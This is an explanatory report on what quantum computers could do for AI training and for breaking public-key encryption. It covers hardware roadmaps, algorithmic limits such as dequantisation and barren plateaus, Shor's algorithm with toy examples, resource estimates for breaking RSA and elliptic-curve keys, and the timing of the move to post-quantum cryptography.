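IBM plans to deliver a machine called Starling by 2029, with 200 logical qubits and more than 100 million operations per job, according to Tom's Hardware's *IBM unveils new 120 qubit processor and software stack*. For a job that long to run reliably, each operation would have to fail less than about once in 100 million times. The logical qubit stored on Nighthawk failed about once in 110 rounds. Larger codes can close this gap quickly if the physical error rate is far enough below the threshold, but IBM has not yet demonstrated this near the necessary scale.

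IBM has delivered some of the parts. Nellis reports in *IBM says key quantum computing error correction algorithm can run* that the company ran its decoder on an AMD chip ten times faster than necessary, a year ahead of schedule. Its links between processors are not yet good enough, because they transfer quantum states with 99.3% accuracy against a target of 99.9%, which is seven times the target error rate.

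IBM's current Nighthawk processor has 120 qubits and supports more than 7,500 operations. IBM says the next version will support 10,000 operations on 520 qubits, and the company plans to link two of these processors in 2027. These are physical qubits, so reaching those numbers would not show that IBM is on track for Starling's 200 logical qubits.

Quantinuum plans its first fully error-corrected machine, Apollo, for 2029. It estimates its technology would need about 30,000 physical qubits for 100 logical ones, compared with about 900,000 for a competing superconducting system. Its machines grew from 6 qubits to 98 in about five years, doubling roughly every 15 months. At that pace, going from 98 to 30,000 would take about ten years. More efficient error-correcting codes could reduce the number needed. The December experiment used a code that fits eight logical qubits into 30 physical ones,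 but Quantinuum has not shown that such a code can match the low error rate of its best stored qubit.

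## What quantum computing would change for AI

Training an AI model consists mostly of an enormous number of multiplications and additions. A training program takes a batch of text or images as numbers, multiplies them by the model's adjustable weights to get a prediction, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. It then repeats this with the next batch. Running a finished model takes the same kind of multiplications, without adjusting the weights. Most of this work can happen in parallel, so AI companies spread it over thousands of chips.

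### Slow steps, slow loading and few results

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, compared one graphics chip, similar to Nvidia's A100, with a hypothetical quantum computer of the coming decades. They assumed that the quantum computer would have 10,000 logical qubits, 50 times as many as IBM plans for 2029, and would take only 10 microseconds per logical operation.

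| | One graphics chip | Future quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplications per second | 195 trillion | 10,500 |
| Data in or out per second | 10,000 gigabits | 1 gigabit |

Suppose training a model takes 10²⁵ multiplications. At full speed, 20,000 of these chips would finish in about a month, while the quantum computer would need about 30 trillion years.

Loading the data is also slow. At one gigabit a second, 60 terabytes of text would take five and a half days to load, compared with 48 seconds for the graphics chip. Measurement destroys the quantum state, so a program that held the text in that state would have to load it again for every run. Measuring 10,000 qubits also gives at most 10,000 bits per run, so reading out a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights, or 1.6 trillion bits, would take at least 160 million runs.

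According to the workshop report *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), quantum operations are unlikely to become faster than ordinary ones. Any advantage for AI therefore depends on finding a quantum algorithm that reaches the same result in far fewer steps. Nobody proposes to train models by doing the same multiplications on a quantum computer.

### The HHL algorithm and its conditions

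Much of the excitement about quantum machine learning began with HHL, an algorithm for solving linear equations, which appear in many methods for finding patterns in data. The problem is to find the unknown numbers x in Ax = b, where A is a table of known coefficients and b is a list of known results. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) showed that a quantum computer can solve a version of this problem in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the number of equations.

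HHL stores b in the amplitudes of a few qubits. Twenty qubits have just over a million amplitudes, enough for a million equations. The table A stretches different directions by different factors. The algorithm splits b into parts along these directions, uses interference to find the factor for each, and divides each part by its factor. The resulting amplitudes are proportional to the solution x.

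Aaronson's essay *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, published in Nature Physics as *Read the fine print* (2015), sets out four conditions for the speed-up.

- The computer must be able to load b quickly. This usually requires quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up many stored values in superposition.
- It must also be able to apply A quickly, which is possible if, for example, each row has only a few entries that are not zero.
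- A must not stretch some directions vastly more than others. The number of steps grows with the ratio κ between the largest and smallest stretch.
- The user must need only a summary of x. Finding any particular one of n unknowns generally means repeating the algorithm about n times, which cancels the speed-up.

A summary can still be useful. For example, if every unknown is either 1 or −1, HHL can estimate what fraction are −1, as *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) explains.

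Loading the data can take longer than HHL saves. The number of steps in HHL grows roughly as log(n) × κ × s/ε, where s is the number of non-zero entries per row and ε the acceptable error. With a trillion equations, a κ of 100, ten entries per row and an error of 1%, that is about 4 million steps, ignoring constant factors. At a millisecond each, they take 67 minutes. A good ordinary method needs roughly n × s × √κ steps, or 100 trillion, which take 28 hours at a billion steps a second. But the quantum computer must also load the table, and ten trillion entries of 16 bits take 44 hours at one gigabit a second, longer than the whole ordinary calculation.

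The loading problem disappears if a short formula generates the table. Aaronson describes an example in which Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse used HHL to calculate how smooth objects scatter radio waves. They checked all four conditions but could not rule out an equally fast ordinary algorithm for the same restricted problem. Harrow and his colleagues proved that HHL can imitate any quantum algorithm, so HHL must be exponentially faster on some linear systems if quantum computers are ever exponentially faster than ordinary ones, but the systems in that proof are highly artificial.

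Small versions of the HHL algorithm already run on quantum computers. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran it on logical qubits, although they did not show that the whole computation was protected from errors.

### Tang's algorithm and what it left standing

For two years, recommending products was the most promising practical use of these methods. In March 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm that predicted which products a customer would like exponentially faster than any known classical algorithm. Ewin Tang removed that exponential advantage in July 2018 with *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018), according to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024).

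The quantum algorithm needed the customers' ratings in a tree-shaped data structure so that it could load them quickly. Tang realised that the same structure lets an ordinary computer pick ratings at random, choosing large ones more often, much as measuring the quantum state would. Customers' tastes follow fairly few patterns, so a modest random sample is enough to make good recommendations. The number of steps in both algorithms then grows only with the logarithm of the numbers of customers and products.

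Researchers call this dequantisation. They soon did the same for other quantum methods, including one for finding the main patterns in a dataset and one for solving linear equations whose tables of coefficients contain few independent patterns. In the earlier comparisons, the quantum computer had a data structure that takes a lot of resources to build, while the ordinary computer had nothing similar.

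A smaller quantum advantage has survived. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) measures a problem's difficulty by a number ρ, which is 1 if a single pattern explains the whole table and larger if many patterns matter. The quantum algorithms look up the data about ρ times, and the best dequantised ones about ρ⁴ times. The paper proves that no ordinary algorithm with this kind of access can do much better than that in the worst case. If ρ is 100, that means on the order of 100 quantum lookups against 100 million ordinary ones.

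This gap is substantial, but the proof counts lookups rather than running time and leaves out the work of building the data structures. It also concerns specially constructed tables, and real data may be easier. The quantum algorithm still needs QRAM, and in practice the ordinary processors needed to keep a QRAM working could often solve the problem themselves.

### What a quadratic speed-up is worth

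The most widely applicable quantum speed-ups are quadratic, like that of Grover's search algorithm. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, calculated how long a quantum computer must run before such a speed-up makes up for its slower steps. If it needs M steps where an ordinary computer needs M^d, the two take equally long when the running time is

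t_Q × (t_Q/t_C)^(1/(d−1))

Here t_Q and t_C are the times for one quantum step and one ordinary step, and d is 2 for a quadratic speed-up.

If checking one candidate in a search takes 100 simple logical operations, a quantum computer that needs 10 microseconds per operation takes 1 millisecond per search step. About 20 of the graphics chips in the earlier comparison can together check 10¹⁵ candidates a second.

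| Speed-up | Quantum steps at break-even | Ordinary steps at break-even | Running time at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 10¹² | 10²⁴ | 32 years |
| Cubic | 10⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 17 minutes |
| Quartic | 10⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 10 seconds |

With a quadratic speed-up, the quantum computer is slower than 20 graphics chips for any search that takes less than about 32 years. Making its steps ten times faster would reduce this break-even time to 116 days, but using ten times as many chips would raise it to more than 300 years. AI companies have far more than 20 chips, and against 100,000 of them the break-even time is about 160,000 years.

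Babbush and his colleagues got similar results from more detailed assumptions. In one example, a quantum version of a common optimisation method took 320 days to break even with a single processor core. Against a million cores it took 880,000 years, but a quartic speed-up would have reduced that to 4.9 hours. Hoefler and his colleagues calculated how complex each step could be for a quantum computer to overtake one classical chip within about two weeks. With a quadratic speed-up, even a single 16-bit multiplication per step made it too slow. They considered many current quantum approaches to speeding up machine-learning training likely dead ends.

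These calculations do not rule out quadratic speed-ups for good. Babbush and his colleagues found that making logical operations a thousand times faster would change the result, though that would probably take a major breakthrough. A quartic speed-up, like the one Chakrabarti and his colleagues proved, is far more promising. But it begins only once the data is in a QRAM, and at the loading rates in Hoefler's comparison, a large dataset could take longer to load than an ordinary computer takes to process it.

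### Barren plateaus

Some researchers have tried to build a quantum counterpart of a neural network, a quantum circuit with adjustable settings, instead of speeding up ordinary networks. An ordinary computer runs the circuit many times, estimates how a small change in each setting would affect the error, and adjusts the settings to reduce it. The dataset can be small, and the circuit might represent patterns that an ordinary network cannot.

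Training a quantum neural network often fails because changing its settings barely changes the error. *Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* (2018) showed that in a large class of random circuits, the average size of this change shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Training then has almost no slope to follow towards a lower error. Ordinary neural networks can have a similar problem as they get more layers, but a normal computer can calculate a tiny slope precisely, while a quantum computer has to estimate it from random measurement results.

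The number of measurements needed to find a slope grows with the inverse square of its size. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) gives a formula in which the square of a typical slope roughly halves with each added qubit. With 50 qubits, finding the slope for one setting would take about 10¹⁵ runs, or 36,000 years at 1,000 runs a second. A better training method does not help, because the function being optimized is still nearly flat. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) lists several methods that fail for this reason, including some that do not use slopes.

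Researchers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit, for example by making it shallow or building in symmetries of the problem. But Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* that these restrictions often remove the need for a quantum computer. The error depends on the overlap between two objects in a mathematical space that grows exponentially with the number of qubits. In such a large space, the overlap is usually almost zero, which produces the plateau. The restrictions keep the calculation in a much smaller part of the space, where the overlap is easy to measure but an ordinary computer can often do the calculation too.

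"Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?" examines the widely used ways of avoiding barren plateaus and finds that an ordinary computer could simulate them all efficiently, in some cases after a quantum computer had collected initial data. This is strong evidence about existing designs but not a general proof. The paper constructs a contrived exception, and a circuit might also train well if its settings start close to a good solution. Larger machines may reveal methods that work for reasons nobody can yet prove, as happened with ordinary neural networks.

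### A saving in memory

The main recent claim of a quantum advantage on ordinary data concerns memory. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to avoid both QRAM and storing the dataset. The quantum computer reads one data point at a time, makes a tiny change to its qubits, and discards the point. In the simplest case, each possible point is marked 0 or 1. Whenever a point marked 1 comes up, the computer slightly rotates the corresponding amplitude. After many random samples, the rotations for each point marked 1 add up to roughly half a turn, which reverses the amplitude's sign. The result is close to what a quantum algorithm would get by looking up all the data in superposition.

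Zhao and his colleagues proved that a small quantum computer can sort data into categories and find its main pattern this way, while an ordinary computer that reads the same stream needs exponentially more memory. The proof doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. In simulations with film reviews and gene-activity data, the quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, while the ordinary methods they tested had to store 10,000 to a million times as many numbers to do the same work.

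The saving is less useful than it sounds because ordinary memory is cheap. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up about a quarter of a gigabyte at four bytes each, less than any phone has. Zhao and his colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory may be faster. Their method has to process the data one sample at a time, so a trillion samples at a millisecond each would take 32 years, although some of the work may be able to run in parallel. The blogger amithagar also reads the result as memory compression rather than a speed-up.

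Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, tried a version of the method on matching DNA sequences. The method needs qubits to keep their state while the whole stream of data arrives, but current quantum platforms generally require a complete program in advance. Markidis therefore had an ordinary computer collect the samples and prepare the circuits, which gives up the guaranteed memory saving. The matching needed relatively few samples, but the circuits were too long for today's machines. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) builds on the same idea in a different theoretical setting and notes that the original method needs more samples when they are correlated.

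The method would be most useful where data arrives too fast to store, as in a particle collider, but AI companies store and reuse their training data. Zhao's Quantum Frontiers post *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* states that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models.

### Quantum data and simulated chemistry

Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data itself is quantum. Suppose a sensor produces many copies of an unknown quantum state. An ordinary approach measures each copy separately, while a quantum computer can hold two copies and measure them together. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved in Science that joint measurement needs exponentially fewer copies to learn some properties, and they reported an experiment on up to 40 qubits of a Google chip. This could help physicists study new materials, but text, images and computer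 code are not quantum data.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *The vast world of quantum advantage* that ordinary computers alone cannot predict some quantum advantages. Today's list of uses may therefore be incomplete, and people may discover useful advantages only once they have large quantum computers to experiment with. This is a good reason to build the machines, but it does not make an advantage in AI training any more likely than one elsewhere.

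Hoefler and his colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising applications, because a short description of a molecule can lead to a very hard calculation. AI models that predict the properties of molecules learn partly from simulations, and ordinary simulations can be inaccurate when electrons affect one another strongly. A quantum computer could supply more accurate training examples for those cases.

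Quantum computers would produce simulation data for AI models slowly. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that a broad practical advantage in chemistry and materials will require between a billion and a trillion quantum operations. Starling, the machine IBM plans for 2029, is supposed to run 100 million, which might be enough for a few specific simulations. If operations run one after another at 10 microseconds each, a billion take almost three hours, so one machine could complete about 3,000 runs of that length a year. Open Molecules 2025, a dataset from Meta and its partners, contains more than 100 million simulations run on ordinary computers. Quantum results would therefore be more useful for checking and correcting a model than for training one from scratch.

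### How AI helps to build quantum computers

So far AI has done more for quantum computing than quantum computing has done for AI. In 2024 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaQubit, a neural network decoder for quantum error correction. On data from a Google chip, it made 6% fewer errors than the most accurate earlier decoder, but it was too slow to correct errors while the chip was running. A Harvard-led group has received $12 million in US federal funds to develop error-correcting codes and decoders with AI, Quantum.world reports.

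AI can also shorten quantum programs. Another DeepMind system, AlphaTensor-Quantum, searches for versions of a circuit that do the same job with fewer resource-intensive T gates. Using fewer of these gates lets a given machine run longer calculations, so better software can partly make up for missing hardware.

AI has also begun to contribute to the theory. Chakrabarti and his colleagues posed a question, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the central proof for their work. The researchers report that the models' first proofs were hard to follow even for experts, and that they spent much of their effort rewriting and checking them.

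### Timing and the feedback loop

Quantum hardware would strengthen AI's feedback loop if it made AI research faster or cheaper, but it is unlikely to arrive in time to affect the nearest forecasts. Jack Clark's forecast of AI that builds its own successor runs to the end of 2028, while IBM and Quantinuum plan their first large error-corrected machines for 2029. Even the far larger machine that Hoefler and his colleagues imagined would be about 19 billion times slower at multiplication than one existing graphics chip, so it could not relieve the shortage of computing power for AI experiments, which consist mostly of training ordinary models.

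Quantum simulations might later help AI indirectly by identifying a material for faster or more efficient chips. Engineers would then have to make the material, test it and adapt factories to it, which would take years. The world's AI computing capacity already grows about 3.3-fold a year without quantum computers.

If AI research accelerates first, quantum computing could advance faster too, especially in decoding and algorithm design. Building and testing the machines would still take time. Quantum computers would become much more important to AI if a quantum algorithm could train useful models much faster than classical methods without having to load much data. No such algorithm is known, and the quantum roadmaps do not depend on finding one.

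## Which encryption a quantum computer would break

Codebreaking suits a quantum computer far better than AI training does. A mathematical pattern connects a public encryption key to its secret counterpart, and quantum computers rely on such patterns for exponential speed-ups. There is also hardly any data to load or read out, because a 2,048-bit key is only 256 bytes. A large enough quantum computer would break some of the most widely used encryption but barely weaken the rest.

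### Public-key and symmetric encryption

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. The usual method is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects stored files and the contents of most internet traffic. It is fast, but both sides need the key beforehand. If two computers have never been in contact, one cannot simply send the key to the other, because an eavesdropper could copy it.

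Public-key cryptography solves this problem with two related keys, one that the owner publishes and one that stays secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the secret key can decrypt it. The owner can also sign a document with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the published one. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks the bank's signature, uses public-key cryptography to agree on a new AES key, and encrypts everything else with AES. Many other systems rely on public keys, including software updates, electronic passports, encrypted messaging and cryptocurrencies (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*).

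Public-key systems rely on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, the key's owner multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product. Anyone who could split the product into its primes could work out the secret key. For RSA-2048, the product has up to 617 digits, and *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best attack using an ordinary computer would take about 2¹¹² operations.

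Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. The secret key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, a standard point G added to itself d times. Repeated doubling makes Q quick to calculate from d. Going from Q back to d takes an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit key, according to the formula in *Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025).

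### How Shor's algorithm works

In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could undo both calculations quickly. His method turns factoring into the problem of finding how often a sequence repeats.

To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and they repeat every four steps. Because the fourth remainder is 1, 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It also equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, so each must share a factor with it. 48 shares the factor 3, and 50 shares the factor 5.

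Some starting numbers don't work. The powers of 14, for example, repeat every two steps, which gives 13 × 15, and neither number helps find the factors. The remedy is to try another starting number.

An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the length of the repeat, called the period. For 15, it can list the remainders, but for a 617-digit number the period can be hundreds of digits long, so this step needs a quantum computer. With four qubits for the exponent, the quantum step works as follows.

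1. Give every exponent from 0 to 15 the same amplitude.
2. Calculate the remainder of 7 to the power of each exponent, for all of them together, and measure the remainder. If it is 4, the exponents still possible are 2, 6, 10 and 14, which are four apart. Measuring the exponent now would give one of them at random and reveal nothing about the spacing.
3. Apply an operation called the quantum Fourier transform. It makes the amplitudes interfere so that only multiples of 16 divided by the period remain, which here are 0, 4, 8 and 12.
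4. Measure the result. A 4 means 4/16, or 1/4, which gives a period of 4. A 12 means 3/4, which also gives 4. An 8 suggests a period of 2, which a quick check rules out, and a 0 reveals nothing, so half of the runs succeed.

The same approach breaks elliptic-curve keys. The quantum computer calculates xG + yQ for all values of x and y together. Because Q is dG, where d is the secret key, the result is (x + dy)G. This stays the same when y rises by 1 and x falls by d, so the key determines how the results repeat. After the Fourier transform, a measurement gives two numbers, u and v, where v is d times u, apart from multiples of the number of points on the curve. On a tiny curve with 31 points and a secret key of 7, a run might give 3 and 21, and dividing 21 by 3 gives the key.

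Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys that are equally hard for an ordinary computer to break. This makes them efficient, but it also means that breaking them takes a smaller quantum computer.

### Why AES survives

AES has no known pattern that Shor's algorithm could exploit, so a quantum attacker has to search for the key with Grover's algorithm. AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and the search takes about 2⁶⁴ steps, one after another. At one microsecond per step, that is roughly 585,000 years. This speed is generous, because each step includes a complete AES encryption, and estimates for Shor's algorithm usually allow 10 microseconds just for the control system to react once.

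Using more machines helps less than in an ordinary search. If a million quantum computers each search a millionth of the AES-128 keys, the search is only a thousand times faster and still takes 585 years. Breaking AES-256 would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or around 10²⁵ years on one machine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still approves AES-128, while several agencies recommend AES-256 for data that must stay secret for a long time.

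The obstacle to breaking AES with a quantum computer is the number of steps rather than the size of the machine. Żarski and colleagues list an attack on AES-128 that needs 2,953 logical qubits, only about twice as many as the most recent attack on RSA-2048 in their table. A longer AES key does not by itself protect web traffic, because an attacker who breaks the public-key step at the start of a connection gets the AES key without searching for it.

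### Estimates of the machine required

The usual benchmark is a Google paper by Gidney and Ekerå (2019), which estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025) reduced the estimate to under a million on the same kind of hardware.

Four more estimates followed in 2026. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) proposed a design with longer links between qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considered atoms that lasers move during the calculation. Babbush and colleagues, including Gidney, estimated what a superconducting machine would need to break elliptic-curve keys. The French company Alice & Bob based its estimate on its own "cat" qubits in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026).

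In the table, the cycle is the time for one round of error checks.

| Date and hardware | Key | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, superconducting | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% errors, 1-microsecond cycle, links only between neighbours |
| May 2025, superconducting | RSA-2048 | 897,864 | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| February 2026, Pinnacle | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 0.1% errors, 1-microsecond cycle, longer links |
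| March 2026, superconducting | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18 or 23 minutes | Similar to 2019 |
| March 2026, movable atoms | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 10,000 | Up to about three years | 0.1% errors, 1-millisecond cycle |
| March 2026, movable atoms | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | About 10 days | Same |
| March 2026, movable atoms | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Same |
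| October 2026, cat qubits | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05% sign errors, 1-microsecond cycle, no bit-flips |
| October 2026, cat qubits | RSA-2048 | About 45,000 | At least 3.14 days | As above, but a bit-flip about once an hour |

The three-year figure is approximate. Cain and colleagues report that running times across their elliptic-curve designs differ by a factor of about 100. They give 10 days for the fastest design in the main text, but "just a few days" in the abstract.

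### Why the estimates are not one trend

Only the 2019 and 2025 estimates are directly comparable. Between them, the number of qubits needed fell 22-fold, halving about every 16 months. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, attributes about a factor of four to better algorithms and the rest to a better physical design. Gidney reduced the number of logical qubits by using arithmetic on small remainders, stored idle logical qubits more densely, and set aside less space for preparing T gates. The running time rose from 8 hours to as much as a week, an increase of up to 21-fold, so the number of qubits multiplied by the running time may have hardly changed. The newer attack needs a much smaller machine, but one that can run for days without interruption.

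The Pinnacle design saves qubits by using codes that pack many logical qubits into one block, but these codes need links between qubits that are not next to each other. Babbush and colleagues object that each qubit would need links to ten others, compared with four in their design, and that the codes still lack efficient decoders. They think a simpler chip with half a million qubits is probably easier to build than a smaller one with such demanding connections.

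Some quantum computers have cycle times a thousand times longer than others. Google's elliptic-curve attack needs 70 million Toffoli gates, the logic operations that do most of its arithmetic. At 15 microseconds each, including overhead, they take about 18 minutes. A machine a thousand times slower would take about 12 days, close to the 10 days in the atom estimate. More qubits can make up for a slow cycle, but it takes many of them. With a 1-millisecond cycle, the Pinnacle design needs 9.5 million qubits to break RSA-2048 in a month.

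A quantum computer's speed matters more for attacking a Bitcoin payment than for attacking a key that stays in use for years, because a payment can reveal a public key shortly before the network records the payment. The network adds a block of payments about every ten minutes. Half of Google's calculation does not depend on the key, so an attacker could do that half in advance and finish the rest about nine minutes after the key appears. The chance that the next block takes longer than that is e^(−0.9), or 41%. On Litecoin, which adds a block every 2.5 minutes, it is below 3%. Even a slow machine could attack the roughly 6.9 million bitcoin whose public keys are already exposed.

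The cat-qubit estimate depends most heavily on the error rate. A cat qubit stores information in an electromagnetic field. Adding photons makes bit-flips, which turn 0 into 1 or 1 into 0, exponentially rarer, while errors in the signs of the amplitudes become only gradually more common. Error correction can then concentrate on the sign errors, which saves many qubits. But the estimate of 22,593 qubits requires bit-flips to be about 100 years apart, far longer than any interval measured so far. With a bit-flip about once an hour, the design needs about 45,000 qubits. Doubling the rate of sign errors raises the number only from 22,593 to 25,673.

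Alice & Bob also has a commercial interest in showing that its qubits are efficient. Its blog post, *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026), gives earlier estimates of about 350,000 qubits in 2023 and just under 100,000 in 2024. Farkas (2026) notes in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* that the latest paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

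Real chips also have defects. *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that Gidney's figure assumes a grid in which every qubit works. A factory that cannot achieve this would have to build a larger chip or accept weaker error correction.

### Google's withheld circuits

Google published the size of its elliptic-curve circuits but not the circuits themselves. Babbush and colleagues argue that full details could help attackers, and they compare their decision to the computer security practice of giving people time to fix a flaw before publishing it. They wanted to publish the size because people who overestimate how large a quantum computer is needed may put off replacing their encryption.

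They published a zero-knowledge proof to back up the totals. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. This one covers a circuit for adding points on the curve that Bitcoin uses, and adding those points is the main work in the attack.

1. Google published a digital fingerprint of the secret circuit, so that it could not substitute another one later.
2. A program generated 9,000 random tests from the circuit's own contents, which made it hard for Google to choose easy ones.
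3. The program checked that the circuit was no larger than claimed and passed the tests.
4. Other software produced a certificate that the program had run correctly, which anyone can check without seeing the circuit.

A circuit that was wrong for one input in 1,000 would have about a 0.01% chance of passing 9,000 random tests. Rare errors are acceptable because Shor's algorithm works as long as the circuit is right for most inputs. The proof is good evidence for the circuit's size, but it does not cover the estimate of half a million physical qubits, which depends on the hardware.

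Within about three months, in June 2026, Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published an equivalent design and its code. It needs about 1.5% more logical qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. The most resource-intensive part of adding two points involves a form of division. His design first records the steps of this calculation and then replays them, which saves both space and multiplications. He wrote that he was following the earlier practice of making such results fully reproducible, and left the arguments for secrecy to others.

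An open competition called ECDSA.fail then invited people to improve the point-addition circuit. Żarski and colleagues report that by late July the best entry used 1,151 logical qubits and about 1.3 million Toffoli gates, roughly half as many gates as Google's smallest circuit. They describe this progress as partly AI-assisted. The comparison with Google's circuit is inexact because the competition's task is slightly simpler than the full attack. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an adaptation for the full attack that adds 11 logical qubits and about 30% more Toffoli gates per addition.

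Also in July, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) reduced the requirement to 835 logical qubits, though with about 27 times as many gates as Schrottenloher's smallest circuit. Google's secrecy therefore kept comparable circuits from the public for only a few months. Its announcement may even have helped other researchers by showing what was possible.

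### How far today's machines are from the estimates

The requirements have fallen because of theoretical work, which does not make existing machines more powerful. IBM's Nighthawk chip has 120 physical qubits, so Google's elliptic-curve attack needs about 4,000 times as many and Gidney's RSA attack about 7,500 times as many. The gap is smaller for machines that use atoms as qubits. Cain and colleagues cite experiments that computed with up to 500 atoms, about a fiftieth of the 26,000 in their 10-day design. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms at once but have not yet computed with an array that large.

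The gap in reliability is wider. Each Toffoli gate takes at least four T gates, so Google's 70 million Toffoli gates need at least 280 million T gates, about 600,000 times the 468 in IBM's July experiment. In the full attack, Toffoli gates have to fail less than about once in 70 million uses.

IBM's planned Starling machine would narrow this gap considerably, but its 200 logical qubits would be less than a quarter of the 835 needed for the smallest of these elliptic-curve attacks.

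A rough calculation shows how much the theoretical work matters. If a 120-qubit machine doubled in size every 15 months, as Quantinuum's machines have, it would take about 22 years to reach the 20 million qubits of the 2019 estimate and about 16 years to reach Gidney's 2025 figure. If the requirement also kept halving every 16 months, the machine would be large enough in about eight years. But the requirement cannot fall forever, and the calculation ignores reliability.

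### When a code-breaking machine might exist

Dallaire-Demers and colleagues project that a quantum computer will be able to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key sometime between 2027 and 2033. They base this on assumptions about hardware, not a survey of experts. The early end of the range looks unlikely because it comes before 2029, when IBM and Quantinuum plan to deliver their fault-tolerant machines. The later years are more plausible, but they still require progress well beyond IBM's Starling.

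Dallaire-Demers and colleagues also published a series of test keys from 6 to 256 bits long, so that anyone can follow progress and have some warning. Pappalardo and colleagues suggest a different milestone, an older kind of 512-bit key that ordinary computers can already break. A quantum attack on it would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes, and would use all the main parts of the RSA-2048 attack.

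Babbush and colleagues doubt that the breaking of small keys would give enough warning, because quantum computing advances in jumps as engineers solve particular problems. Breaking a 256-bit key takes about eight times as many logical qubits as breaking a 32-bit key, and roughly 500 times as many gates. If physical errors are at a tenth of the error-correction threshold, raising the code distance by six reduces logical errors a thousandfold, which is enough for the longer calculation. A team that could already make large numbers of reliable qubits might therefore progress quickly from 32-bit to 256-bit keys. It might also keep its progress secret, and the public could first learn of a code-breaking machine when someone uses it to steal cryptocurrency.

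## Whether encryption can be replaced in time

Engineers began replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography years before anyone could build a machine to break them. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers and should resist attacks by quantum ones. Unlike most efforts to keep up with a technology, this one can be measured, because governments have set deadlines, companies publish how much traffic they have converted, and researchers estimate when a code-breaking machine might exist.

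### Harvest now, decrypt later

Finishing the replacement before a code-breaking machine exists may still be too late, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted data today and decrypt it once such a machine exists. This tactic is called harvest now, decrypt later. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the US National Security Agency (NSA) as saying that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose.

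The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that replacing the encryption takes, and z the number of years until a code-breaking machine exists. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z

Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years, replacing the encryption takes 8, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 12. The last message under the old encryption is sent in year 8 and must stay secret until year 18, but the machine can read it from year 12, so it is exposed for 6 years. Messages sent before year 2 are safe because they no longer need to be secret when the machine arrives. Messages sent between years 2 and 8 are exposed for up to 6 years, even though the owner finished the replacement four years before the machine arrived.

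There is usually more time to replace signatures, because nobody can forge one until the machine exists. For a signature that a browser checks only once, x is zero, and the same 8-year replacement finishes four years before the machine arrives. Equipment that can only check old signatures is an exception. A device bought in year 7 and used for 15 years would accept forged software updates from year 12 to year 22.

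### Lattices and the new standards

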